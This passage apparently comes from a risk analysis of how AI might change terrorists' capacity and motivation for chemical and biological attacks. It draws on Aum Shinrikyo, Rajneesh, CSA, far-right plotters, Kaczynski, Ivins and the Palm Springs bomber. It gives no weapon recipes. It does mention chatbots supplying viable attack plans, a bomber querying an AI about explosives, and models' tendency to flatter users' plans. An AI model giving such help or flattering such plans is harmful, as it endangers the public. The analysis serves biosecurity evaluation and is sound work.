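Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga circle with fifteen followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he taught at first that Aum could avert a coming catastrophe if enough people became enlightened. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, and it had many more followers in Russia. The group ran electronics businesses and restaurants and required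 members to sign over their estates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. Estimates of its wealth in 1995 run as high as a billion dollars. Aum recruited young graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life.

Aum's first killings were meant to protect the group. In 1988 a follower died during religious exercises and the leaders hid his death. Early the next year they murdered a member who was about to leave and tell the public about it. In November 1989 they killed Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara justified these murders with a doctrine called poa, under which a spiritual master could help a dead person to a better rebirth. By this reasoning, killing an opponent saved him from the sin of opposing Aum. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reports that Nakagawa Tomomasa, a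 doctor whom Asahara ordered to take part in the Sakamoto murders, was elated to be chosen.

In February 1990 Aum ran candidates for parliament, spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. Asahara blamed a conspiracy. That spring he told his followers that humanity had lost its chance of universal salvation, that only they would survive, and that those who rejected Aum deserved punishment. By then, members with scientific training had started work on biological weapons.

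### Five years of weapons work

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) gives the fullest account of the weapons programmes. It was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and draws on interviews with the group's former leaders and letters from them, according to CNAS (2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, believes nobody had previously questioned those leaders in detail about the biological work. Much of the account therefore depends on what prisoners, some of them sentenced to death, remembered of events some twenty years earlier.

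Aum's biological programme failed completely. In 1990 members released what they thought was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases, and nobody noticed. They turned to anthrax in 1992, and their releases in 1993 also harmed no one. Tucker counts ten failed biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. In October 1992 some members also visited Congo hoping to acquire the Ebola virus, apparently without success. Aum is therefore one of very few organisations known to have wanted a contagious agent.

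Aum had some relevant expertise. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then did doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Bleek nevertheless calls the programme's failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several separate problems might have been enough to stop an attack. He blames the group's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task.

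The chemical programme was more successful. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring more than 500. The intended victims included judges hearing a land dispute involving Aum. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains that met near the government ministries. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a count of 13 dead and 6,252 injured. Other sources give 12 deaths, and some recent counts give 14 because a woman the attack had left bedridden died in 2020. Injury figures vary far more because many people who went to hospital were frightened but had only slight symptoms or none.

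Danzig and colleagues, in findings that Wittes reprints, concluded that Aum's chemical capability was greater than the Tokyo subway attack revealed. They also warned against taking comfort from failures, because significant failures had preceded or accompanied Aum's successes and the group kept trying.

The police could probably have stopped Aum much earlier. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers collected samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. Yet even weak policing disrupted its weapons work. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in the autumn of 1990, Aum assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed.

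### What Aum was trying to do

Bleek thinks Asahara first taught that Aum would prevent the apocalypse, then that Aum would survive it, and finally that Aum should hasten it. He thinks the election defeat probably triggered the last change. On this reading, the attacks were meant to help bring about the end of the world, and a more effective weapon would have killed many more people.

Ian Reader, a British scholar of Japanese religion, writes in *Spectres and shadows* (2002) that one error in official reports on Aum was the idea that the group was trying to bring about a final war. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's history, which draws heavily on his work, instead describes a movement that turned violent because it was failing. It was not producing enough enlightened followers, had crimes to hide, and was quarrelling with families, neighbours and journalists. Asahara's prophecies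 grew darker as these troubles accumulated.

The timing of the subway attack supports this second reading. Asahara learned on 18 March 1995 that a police raid was likely and ordered the attack the same day. It took place on 20 March in the National Police Agency's district, and the raids began on 22 March. The project's history concludes that he probably wanted to cause chaos and avert the raid. The Matsumoto attack also had a practical target, the judges.

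Others attribute Aum's violence to ordinary political ambition. The group had run candidates for parliament, and in June 1994 it announced its own government with Asahara as "sacred ruler". This ambition was compatible with apocalyptic belief, since Asahara expected his followers to inherit whatever was left after the apocalypse.

Neither police pressure nor the land dispute can explain the whole programme. Aum began trying to poison Tokyo in 1990, five years before the raid it feared, and it built a three-storey chemical weapons plant, far more than it needed to distract detectives. Most plausibly, Aum's beliefs made mass killing acceptable, and its conflicts with outsiders largely determined when and whom it attacked. The dispute over motive matters less for judging what a better weapon would have done, because Aum's members were willing to kill large numbers of strangers whether they hoped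 to start Armageddon or to punish voters. They had already released what they believed was a deadly toxin near an airport.

Aum also still needed supporters to some extent. It denied responsibility for the attacks and even claimed that its enemies were spraying sarin on its commune. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes. The leaders avoided disapproval from ordinary members by keeping them ignorant, and any who helped did so unknowingly. Once senior figures began confessing, 80 to 90 percent of the membership left. Some surely left because the police were arresting hundreds of people, but the exodus suggests that most followers had not joined to take part in mass murder.

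### Oregon and Arkansas

The Rajneesh commune, whose leaders carried out the 1984 food poisoning in Oregon, also had an apocalyptic side. Its guru, Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, predicted that AIDS would kill two-thirds of humanity. The poisoning arose from a dispute with the local county over the commune's right to build and was unrelated to that prophecy. The commune's leaders wanted control of the county's governing body, so they brought in several thousand homeless people whom they hoped to register as voters, and used the poisoning to test whether illness could keep other voters at home.

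A small circle around the guru's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, carried out the attack with a disease that seldom kills. A prediction that most of humanity would die did not make them want to kill most of the county's residents. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the truth emerged only a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused Sheela of crimes. The leaders behaved much like the group in the earlier model that has something to lose but expects to escape blame.

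The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord (CSA) is closer to the popular picture of an apocalyptic group that wants to hasten the end. The CSA was a commune of roughly a hundred people in rural Arkansas that followed Christian Identity, a white supremacist theology whose believers often expect a final race war. According to Jessica Stern's chapter on the group in *Toxic Terror*, its leaders stored cyanide in the mid-1980s and planned to poison people in American cities because they believed this would speed the Messiah's return. In April 1985 federal agents surrounded the commune over other crimes. Its leader, James Ellison, surrendered after four days, and the agents found the cyanide when they searched the site.

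CSA intended to kill large numbers of people but lacked the competence, and specialists have judged that its plan could not have worked on that scale. Its intention was also weaker than its doctrine implied. Kerry Noble, the second-in-command, later described carrying a bomb into a church with a gay congregation in 1984, looking at the people around him and deciding not to set it off. Nakagawa had felt honoured by a similar order. Both men had accepted a teaching that permitted murder, so the teaching alone does not explain why only one of them killed.

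### Whether belief predicts mass killing

After 1995, many officials treated Aum as the model of a new kind of terrorist. The FBI's *Project Megiddo*, a report on possible violence around the year 2000, cited Aum's use of chemical weapons as a watershed. Reader objects that such reports turned one unusual group into a "textbook case". He rejects the parallel they suggest between Aum and the Christian Identity movement, and the assumption that a date such as 2000 triggers violence. The wave of apocalyptic attacks that some had feared in 2000 did not occur.

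In a later article, Reader reports that security specialists have debated whether the attention to Aum led the United States to underestimate more conventional terrorism before September 11. He also finds that Aum still appears in military training manuals as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism.

Apocalyptic belief is a poor predictor of mass murder because it is so common. Suppose a country has 1,000 apocalyptic groups, exactly one of them will attempt mass murder, and no other kind of group will. Even though the only attacker holds apocalyptic beliefs, an officer who investigated groups for holding them would be wrong about 999 of the 1,000.

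Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from extremist groups and cults to Russian roulette, in which many chambers prove harmless but some are loaded, according to a newspaper column quoted in CNAS's announcement of the study. The comparison conveys the stakes fairly but does not indicate how common dangerous groups are. Binder counted 44 events by cults of every kind in 35 years, which suggests that such groups are rare.

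A group's conduct is a better warning sign than its doctrine, so a sect that has killed a defector deserves far more concern than one that has only announced a date for the end of the world. Before it made any biological weapon, Aum had beaten members, concealed a death and murdered four people. Danzig and colleagues found that once the leaders had accepted violence, they showed no evident resistance to moving from conventional weapons to chemicals and disease. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed anyone who objected. Bleek adds that taking part in earlier crimes made it harder for members of the inner circle to leave.

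### What AI would change for a group like Aum

Aum's leaders did most of the important work themselves. This kept the programmes secret, but according to Danzig and colleagues it also significantly limited the skills available to them. They expect other groups to face the same trade-off. A language model could ease this trade-off, because leaders could consult it on unfamiliar subjects without telling another person. Aum's chief biologist was working partly outside his training, and several of the specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview thought a model helped most in that situation.

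The group was also persistent, and small improvements in the chance of success matter more over repeated attempts. Suppose an attack requires success at four independent stages, each with a 20 percent chance. The overall chance is 0.16 percent. If AI doubles the chance at two of the stages, the total rises fourfold to 0.64 percent, which is still tiny. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 1.6 to 6.2 percent. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Aum's ten attempts were hardly independent, since a group can repeat the same error. AI advice would matter more than the calculation implies if it helped a group learn from failure, and less if it confirmed the group's errors.

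Aum's history gives good reasons to expect less from AI than this. The group had enough books, money and educated people, but its leaders lacked good judgement. Danzig and colleagues found that its hierarchy helped to start and fund the programmes but then gave power to people who were badly placed to make decisions about them. Members searched a Serbian archive for designs of earthquake machines and bought land in Australia to mine uranium. Bleek attributes the group's return to biological weapons in 1992 to Asahara's whims.

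A chatbot's advice would have passed through the same leaders. A frank chatbot might have told Asahara what his disciples would not, but he could have ignored it, and language models tend to agree with their users. Current models are also weak at the judgement Aum lacked most, if the drug-discovery test by Reilly and colleagues is a fair guide.

Laboratory skill would also have remained an obstacle. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, speaking at the launch of the CNAS study, said growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel". Written advice conveys such tacit knowledge poorly. He thought people with the right training could manage chemical work more easily, and Aum had trained chemists. AI would therefore have had less to add to the group's chemical work, which was already strong, and would have faced more obstacles in helping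 with its weaker biological work.

Nor can a model prevent a police raid, the fear of which was enough to make Aum dismantle its facilities in 1990.

AI would probably have improved Aum's biological work somewhat without making success likely. How much it would have helped depends on why the programme failed. If Bleek is right that bungling was about half of the trouble, better advice could have helped, provided that the leaders listened. Nobody can test this, and Danzig and colleagues caution that even retrospective accounts of such programmes have many gaps.

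### Smaller sects

AI assistance may make a larger difference to groups that could never have recruited scientists as Aum did. Suppose one member in 500 has useful scientific training and would agree to help. A sect that needs five such people would need about 2,500 members. If a model can do part of the advisory work and the sect needs only two, about 1,000 members would be enough. There are far more small sects than large ones, so even a small risk from each could add up.

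However, a sect with a tenth of Aum's members would usually have about a tenth of its money, and would still need premises, materials and experienced people. CSA shows that a small commune's plan can be far from workable. CSA's leaders might have learned from an AI model that their plan was hopeless. They might then have given up or looked for a better one, and it is not known which response is more common.

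Isolation also makes a group's mistakes harder to catch. Aum's members cut their ties with family and lived among people who shared their beliefs, while the leaders silenced critics, so few people remained who could point out a mistake. A smaller sect has even fewer. A chatbot offers some contact with the outside world, but it answers the questions a user thinks to ask, and a user with a fixed false belief tends to ask the wrong ones. Because a chatbot might also contradict the leader's teaching, a leader who demands total obedience has reason to forbid his followers to use it and keep it for himself, which would leave the person with the worst judgement as its only user.

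Evaluators can reasonably treat apocalyptic groups as a rare but serious source of attempts, especially with contagious agents. Aum's interest in Ebola suggests that such a group may not share the usual fear of an epidemic, although Aum expected its members to survive. The most informative test for this type of group would involve a few people with scientific training in a neighbouring field, plenty of money and several years, as Aum had, rather than a complete beginner with a few weeks. Police often have early warning that tests of a model don't measure, because a sect that pursues these weapons has often already committed crimes against its members, whose families are usually the first to complain.

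## Single-issue movements, the extreme right and people acting alone

Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers it could lose by carrying out a biological or chemical attack. Smaller and looser actors differ widely in how much support they would lose. Animal-rights and anti-abortion movements depend on donations and public sympathy. A neo-Nazi cell may care only about the opinion of strangers online, some of whom would applaud a massacre, and some people who act alone want nobody's approval.

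### Causes that need public sympathy

In November 1984 the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a British network of animal-rights activists, announced that it had poisoned Mars bars in shops around the country. Mars had helped pay for tooth-decay experiments on monkeys. The company withdrew its chocolate at a cost of millions of pounds, and within days the activists admitted that the poisoning was a hoax.

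The hoax punished the company without harming anyone who ate chocolate. A real poisoning would have discredited a movement that campaigns against cruelty, and the ALF's own guidelines tell activists to avoid injuring any animal, including humans. Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the choice, since crude tampering takes no scientific training. A few activists have gone beyond hoaxes, but Binder counts only eight animal-rights attacks or attempts in 35 years.

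Opponents of abortion account for 22 of the incidents. Many of these were probably releases of foul-smelling chemicals inside clinics, a common tactic in the 1990s that closed buildings but seldom caused lasting injury. Later the movement's violent fringe took up anthrax hoaxes. In the autumn of 2001, while the real anthrax letters were killing people, an escaped prisoner named Clayton Waagner posted more than 500 letters containing harmless powder to abortion clinics. He signed them as the Army of God, a name violent opponents of abortion had used since the 1980s. He knew no biology and killed nobody, but he disrupted clinics across the country.

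Such hoaxes were already common by then. According to Tucker, the FBI recorded more than 150 anthrax hoaxes of all kinds in 1998, up from one in 1997. Tucker suspected that sensational news coverage, films and novels had made the weapons glamorous to potential offenders.

Anti-abortion extremists have carried out hoaxes, but they have also murdered doctors and clinic staff. Eric Rudolph, who bombed two clinics, also set off a bomb in a crowded park during the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, killing one woman and injuring more than a hundred people. But a contagious disease would also kill pregnant women and infants, which people who claim to defend unborn life would struggle to justify. AI has little to offer these movements, because a hoax requires no scientific knowledge and someone who wants to kill a particular doctor can use a gun.

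### The extreme right's online audience

Since the 1980s, American white supremacists have urged their followers to fight in small independent cells. This strategy, which they call leaderless resistance, was meant to protect them from informers, but it also means that no leader can forbid an attack. Attackers still have an audience, which is largely online. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, neo-Nazi channels on the messaging app Telegram celebrated him as a "saint". The man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 named him as an inspiration. In the earlier model of a group's decision, B is negative for attackers like these, because they gain admirers when people know who did it.

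Admirers online can supply praise and propaganda, but they rarely provide a place to work or trained colleagues. The record of plots reflects this. Koehler and Popella (2020), in *Mapping Far-right Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Terrorism Efforts*, found 31 far-right CBRN incidents in Western countries since 1970, fewer than one a year. Lone actors were behind most of them, often middle-aged and comparatively well-educated men. Their motives were mostly secular, such as neo-Nazism, and they tended to choose victims indiscriminately. Koehler and Popella judged them generally inept with the technology.

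In an earlier article, *Beware of CBRN Terrorism*, Koehler and Popella (2017) gave a different impression. They wrote that most far-right plotters belonged to groups or networks and that right-wing terrorists had rarely aimed at mass casualties. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a member of a neo-Nazi network can still plot alone, and someone who doesn't care whom he poisons may still expect to poison only a few people.

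Their cases vary widely in seriousness. William Christopher Gibbs, a member of a white supremacist movement, came to the FBI's attention in 2017 after his experiments with ricin put him in hospital. Ian Davison, who led a British group called the Aryan Strike Force, made ricin and became the first British citizen convicted of producing a chemical weapon. He never used it, and investigators' estimates of how many people it could have killed varied widely, with some as high as 1,000. Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist who worked in an Ohio laboratory, obtained plague bacteria in the 1990s but harmed nobody. In Georgia in 2011, the FBI arrested four militia members in their sixties and seventies, whom an informant had been recording, over a plot that involved ricin.

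Koehler and Popella observe that the more serious plots came from educated people with access to equipment. They say the plotters ranged from career criminals to senior biodefence researchers at US Army institutions. The mention of senior researchers seems to refer to Bruce Ivins, whom few specialists would call a far-right terrorist. Without him, the far right's technical record looks much weaker.

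They also predicted that the danger would grow once a later American government tried to suppress a movement that had gained confidence under Donald Trump's first administration. They expected militias to want chemical or biological weapons mainly to deter a crackdown. Nothing in the public record supports this so far, and Binder's count for the extreme right, which goes up to the end of 2024, is low.

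Some later cases show a greater willingness to kill. In March 2020 the FBI's New York office warned that racist extremists were urging followers who caught COVID-19 to pass it on to police officers and Jews. The disease would also spread to white people, but some neo-Nazis, known as accelerationists, might accept those deaths because they want society to collapse so that they can build a white state in its place. Posting the idea took no effort or courage, however, and nobody is known to have carried out an organised campaign of this kind.

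American prosecutors accused Michail Chkhikvishvili, the Georgian leader of a neo-Nazi network called the Maniac Murder Cult, of recruiting someone to give poisoned sweets to Jewish and minority children in New York. He pleaded guilty in 2025. His recruit was an undercover FBI employee, so no attack was going to happen. The plan would have appalled supporters of almost any nationalist movement, but Chkhikvishvili expected it to add to his group's reputation.

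### R.I.S.E. and the Unabomber

Some people blame humanity as a whole, so they have no constituency to offend. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives several examples from the edges of radical environmentalism. The Gaia Liberation Front described humans as a cancer on the planet. In 1989 *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for a virus that would kill only people, although its mocking tone suggests it was meant more as a provocation than a plan.

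One small group, R.I.S.E., began work on a plan to kill almost everyone with disease and repopulate the earth with a few chosen survivors. Its founders, two college students named Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, believed that humanity was destroying nature. They later reduced the plan to an attack on the Chicago area. Two of their recruits went to the police, and Chicago police arrested the founders in 1972 before anyone was harmed.

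Schwandner and Pera had no supporters to lose, but they needed recruits, both for the work and for the new society they imagined, and those recruits stopped the plot. With AI, the students could have had some of their questions answered without revealing whom they meant to kill, but this particular plan would still have required telling people, because the new society needed members.

Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, told nobody what he was planning. A former mathematics professor who had moved to a cabin in Montana, he sent or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He wanted industrial civilisation to collapse, but Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, notes that he did not want humanity to die out. Torres thinks someone with his beliefs might use a disease as a weapon if one were within reach. Kaczynski himself never seems to have tried this,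 and spent years improving bombs he could make by hand.

Kaczynski also cared what people thought of him. He wrote to newspapers in the name of a group that did not exist, and offered to stop killing if they published his 35,000-word essay. *The Washington Post* printed it in September 1995, his brother recognised the ideas and the style, and the FBI arrested him the following April. His concern for what readers thought had not stopped him from killing, but it led to his capture. His case also shows that lone actors may not give up quickly. His first bombs did little damage, and seven years passed before one killed anybody.

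### Bruce Ivins, the insider

Of the individuals described here, only Ivins is suspected of killing people with a biological agent, and he had worked on anthrax at the US Army's biodefence institute for about twenty years. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's case but could not prove it.

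If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, as the FBI concluded, he probably did not want mass death. Investigators believed that he feared for the anthrax vaccine programme he worked on and wanted to show that the country needed it. In some of the letters, the sender advised readers to take penicillin, which suggests an attempt to frighten people rather than to kill as many as possible. Whoever sent the letters also made them look like the work of Islamists, and so did not want credit.

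Ivins's case shows why a person's training can matter more than their ideology. An insider has little need for AI, so the relevant defences are laboratory security and attentive colleagues. The harder case for evaluators is someone with some of his training but none of his access, because AI might fill some of the gaps in that person's knowledge.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, drove a bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and set it off. The explosion killed only him and, according to Baumgartner (2025), injured four others. The Department of Justice says Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that not existing is best. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) links him to efilism (from "life" spelled backwards), which extends the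 case against having children to all life that can suffer.

Bartkus seems to have chosen the clinic as a symbol. In a recording that investigators attribute to him, he called himself "anti-life" and described fertility treatment as the epitome of the ideology he opposed, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025). When that article was published, investigators had not said why he picked that particular clinic or whether he meant to die.

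He is one of the few people with such beliefs known to have consulted an AI system. Two Row Times' *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he asked an AI chat application about explosives in January 2025. Nobody has shown that the answers made the bomb more powerful or gave him information he could not have found elsewhere.

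Prosecutors alleged that Bartkus also had help from Daniel Park, a man from the Seattle area who shared his views. They said Park supplied materials and had visited him months earlier to experiment with explosives. OPB describes Park as a frequent poster in an online forum for people opposed to having children. Park died in custody before trial. If the charges were true, he gave Bartkus materials and a partner for hands-on experiments, neither of which a chatbot could provide. Righetti's definition of a lone actor includes two people acting together, but even this pair depended on an online community to meet.

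Baumgartner places the bombing in a troubling trend of attacks inspired by nihilism. The bombing is weaker evidence of a trend towards biological attacks. Bartkus held one of the most extreme beliefs about human life, but he used it to justify attacking one building with a conventional bomb.

### Torres's argument

The philosopher Émile P. Torres has argued since 2016 that scholars of human extinction pay too much attention to dangerous technologies and too little to the people who might use them. Torres asks readers to compare two worlds. In the first, almost everyone can get a weapon that would destroy humanity, but they are all pacifists. In the second, only one such weapon exists, but the quarter of the population who can use it are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, although it has fewer weapons.

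Torres argues that most terrorists would not use a weapon capable of wiping out humanity, because their goals require people to survive. The IRA, for example, could not have united Ireland that way. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) adds that anyone who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death as well as everyone else's. That excludes most states and political groups, since even an organisation that uses suicide bombers expects its community to survive.

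The remaining candidates include apocalyptic believers, environmental extremists who think nature would be better off without people, and strict negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is only about reducing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that negative utilitarianism seems to require a benevolent person to destroy the world, since the dead cannot suffer. The last type is individuals with private grievances, whom Torres considers possibly the most numerous. Torres suggests that the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would probably have pressed a button that killed everyone if they had had one.

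In 2018 Torres developed the argument by reviewing cases of real people who had said they wanted humanity to die or wanted to destroy civilisation. Such people could do little while only states had powerful technology. Torres argues that they become a serious danger as that technology spreads to small groups and individuals.

The argument depends on large numbers of people. Torres gives an example about accidents, in which 500 people each have access to a doomsday button and a 1 percent chance of pressing it by mistake in a given decade. The chance that at least one of them does is about 99 percent. The same arithmetic applies to deliberate attacks, but the 99 percent figure depends on the button always working. If each of the 500 instead has a 1 percent chance of attempting an attack, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance of a catastrophe in the decade falls to about 0.5 percent,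 which would still be alarming.

An attack that took only the press of a button would also remove the time and work that give people a chance to change their minds. The Columbine killers hated people they knew and planned an attack they could watch. Such anger might not survive months of tedious laboratory work directed at strangers. Airline pilots provide a rough test of how often people kill when they have the means at hand, because a pilot can kill everyone aboard by crashing the plane. Investigators have suspected pilots of doing so deliberately in only a handful of crashes, including the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which the co-pilot killed 149 other people. But airlines screen pilots, so the comparison probably understates how often members of the general public would do it.

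### How few have acted

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, groups such people by four possible aims. The table pairs each aim with a case, though the fit is approximate, particularly for Aum Shinrikyo, whose motives scholars dispute, and for Bartkus, whose beliefs implied far more than he attempted.

| Aim | Closest case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | R.I.S.E. | Recruits told the police; no attack |
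| Destroy civilisation | Kaczynski | 16 conventional bombs; three deaths |
| Start a global or apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo, on one reading | Failed biological attacks; sarin attacks that killed about 20 |
| End human life | Bartkus, judging by his beliefs | One conventional bomb; only he died |

In two of the four cases, a group did serious work on a biological weapon. The other two cases were individuals who used bombs. This is a very small sample, limited to people who came to public attention, but it gives little support to the idea of a lone misanthrope preparing an epidemic.

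Kallenborn and Ackerman accept Torres's premise that, of the roughly eight billion people alive, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they think terrorists are extremely unlikely to succeed in the near to medium term, because the few who have tried were far less capable than their ambitions required.

They also find the need for cooperation somewhat reassuring. One person can arrive at a murderous philosophy alone, but few ideologies can persuade several competent people to help kill everyone. For example, they knew of no violent actor who had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. Bartkus came close two years later, and the only collaborator named in the complaint was a man he had met online.

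AI could erode this protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million wants to kill on this scale and that one in a hundred of those has useful scientific training. A country of 100 million people would then contain 100 people who want to kill on this scale, only one of them trained. A plan that needed three trained people could not start. If a model let one trained person do the work of three, that person could attempt it alone. If a model made training unnecessary, all 100 would be potential attackers. The trials with novices suggest that models were still a long way from making training unnecessary in 2025. Letting one trained person do the work of three would require less from a model, but no experiment has tested whether models can do this.

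### What lone actors have managed

Tucker cites a 1994 survey of more than 244 chemical and biological incidents since the First World War that found political motives in only 25 percent. Criminals, disgruntled employees and people with severe mental illness were responsible for the rest. Robert Blitzer, a former head of domestic counterterrorism at the FBI, told Congress in 1998 that the perpetrators of domestic incidents were generally either unstable individuals with personal grudges or extremists from right-wing groups.

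Ackerman and Pinson's *An Army of One* (2014) used START's data to compare ideological lone actors and small autonomous cells with formal terrorist groups. The lone actors' plots and attacks were cruder, smaller and less frequent than the groups', and their motives tended to be narrower and more personal. In an earlier summary of the same research, START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, Pinson said that they hardly behaved like the feared "super-empowered individual".

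Lone actors and cells were responsible for 14 percent of the 458 events that the summary covers from 1990 to 2011. Surprisingly, 51 percent of their events ended in an attack, compared with 42 percent for formal organisations. The higher share need not mean greater skill, since simple plans are easier to carry out. Righetti's count from a later edition gives individuals a much lower success rate, 26 percent. The earlier figure includes small cells, however, and the later edition may also have recorded more plots that came to nothing.

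Ackerman and Pinson also found that lone actors largely fit their ambitions to their abilities. The typical lone actor has wanted something small and used something simple. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe ambition far beyond ability, but only among the tiny minority who want to destroy humanity. The typical pattern is reassuring about the past but less so about AI. If people have aimed low because they knew they could not do more, their modest plans are not evidence that they would refuse a deadlier weapon. In *Gauging the Threat*, Ackerman and Pinson (2013) argued that as technology made chemical and biological agents easier to acquire, the biggest threat could come from lone attackers.

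Simpler weapons are still the usual choice. The ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, examined 67 right-wing terrorist incidents in the United States and found that a quarter involved incendiary devices and 18 percent explosives. Guns are also easy to get there, so a chatbot would change an attacker's choice only if it made a biological attack seem worth months of extra work.

### Little restraint and little help

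These months also give other people time to notice. Koehler and Popella found that many far-right plotters had repeatedly threatened to use chemical or biological weapons in front of friends, relatives or bystanders. Even those acting alone had usually become more agitated and withdrawn over time. Recruits informed on R.I.S.E., and Bartkus left recordings on a website.

This protection is uneven. Police caught William Krar, a Texan with 65 pipe bombs and a store of cyanide, only because a package of false identity documents he mailed went to the wrong address. He never explained what he meant to do. Researchers hear more about people who talked than about people who kept quiet, so the share of plotters who give themselves away is probably lower than it is among known cases.

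Lone actors have little to restrain them and few people to help them. Someone who wants to kill strangers, expects to die and answers to nobody has little reason to stop, so any real increase in ability is more likely to make them more dangerous. Righetti identifies specialised laboratory skills and the planning of a complex operation as two of the main barriers that now make epidemic attacks by lone actors very unlikely. A future model might be able to coach someone in both.

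How much this matters depends on which lone actor uses the model. Someone like Gibbs might learn enough to avoid poisoning himself but still be far from having a weapon that could kill many people. A person with a biology degree, savings and Kaczynski's patience is a more serious concern, though a rarer one, and evaluators can learn very little about such a person from the novice trials.

AI may also change how lone actors give themselves away, since a plotter who uses a model instead of recruits may leave a record of his questions. Bartkus's conversation about explosives took place in January but became public only in June, after the bombing. If someone had recognised its significance earlier, it might have exposed the plot, as the two recruits did in Chicago. Nobody else would have the chance to notice such a conversation if the user ran the model on his own computer.

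## Whether easier means create new intentions

Most analyses of AI and terrorism start with someone who already wants to attack and consider how much more that person could do with a model's help. Alexe, for example, studies how chatbots might speed up the move from intent to a workable toxin plot. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, 2026) covers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack.

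Treating motive as fixed simplifies testing, because evaluators can measure a model's capabilities but not people's intentions. But this assumption may be wrong. If easier attacks tempt people who would otherwise never have considered one, these analyses understate the danger. Alternatively, AI could make every kind of attack easier, and violent people could keep using guns and bombs. Talking to a chatbot might also strengthen or weaken someone's wish to kill, regardless of what they learn about weapons.

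### Expected success

In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper hijacked an American airliner, collected a $200,000 ransom and parachuted out of the plane. About fifteen people tried similar hijackings the following year, and none got away with it. They had presumably wanted money before 1971, but Cooper's hijacking made the crime look feasible, even though nobody knew whether he had survived the jump.

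If would-be attackers respond to feasibility in the same way, AI could increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one works. Suppose the number of attempts is proportional to pᵉ, where p is the chance of success and e measures how strongly people respond to it. Expected successes equal attempts times p, so they are proportional to p¹⁺ᵉ. If AI doubles p and everyone knows it, expected successes double when e is 0, rise about 2.8 times when e is 0.5, and quadruple when e is 1. An evaluator who treats motive as fixed assumes that e is 0.

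Nobody has measured e for biological or chemical attacks, and it must differ between actors. It should be highest among people deterred only by the difficulty, and zero or even negative for a movement that expects blame. Experts' estimates of how often people would attempt one, such as those Righetti collected, come from a period when such an attack looked hopeless to almost everyone.

People can also become more confident of success when their real chance has not risen. Overly agreeable answers from a model might convince a novice that a plan with little or no chance of success will work. More people would then try and fail, and a few more would succeed if the real chance is above zero. Practical work may correct some of this overconfidence. The AI users in Hong's trial lost confidence in the models over eight weeks in the laboratory, but someone who is still planning doesn't get that correction.

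### Choosing between weapons

AI also helps with conventional attacks. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained viable plans for bombings and other attacks from four leading chatbots. If AI makes both bombings and biological attacks easier, an attacker may have no more reason than before to switch to biological weapons.

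Terrorists have responded in the past to changes in how difficult one method is relative to others. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that hijackings fell after American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, while other kinds of hostage-taking increased. The attackers seem to have switched methods while keeping the same aims.

The earlier model of a group's decision can show who might switch to a biological weapon. For an attacker with no supporters to lose, the value of an attack is its chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 1 to 10 percent for a biological attack and from 50 to 60 percent for a bombing. The biological attack has a cost of 0.5 and the bombing 0.3, and a successful bombing is worth 3. One attacker values a successful biological attack at 10, while another, who wants as many deaths as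 possible, values it at 100.

| Attacker | Bombing, without AI | Biological attack, without AI | Bombing, with AI | Biological attack, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values a biological attack at 10 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Values a biological attack at 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

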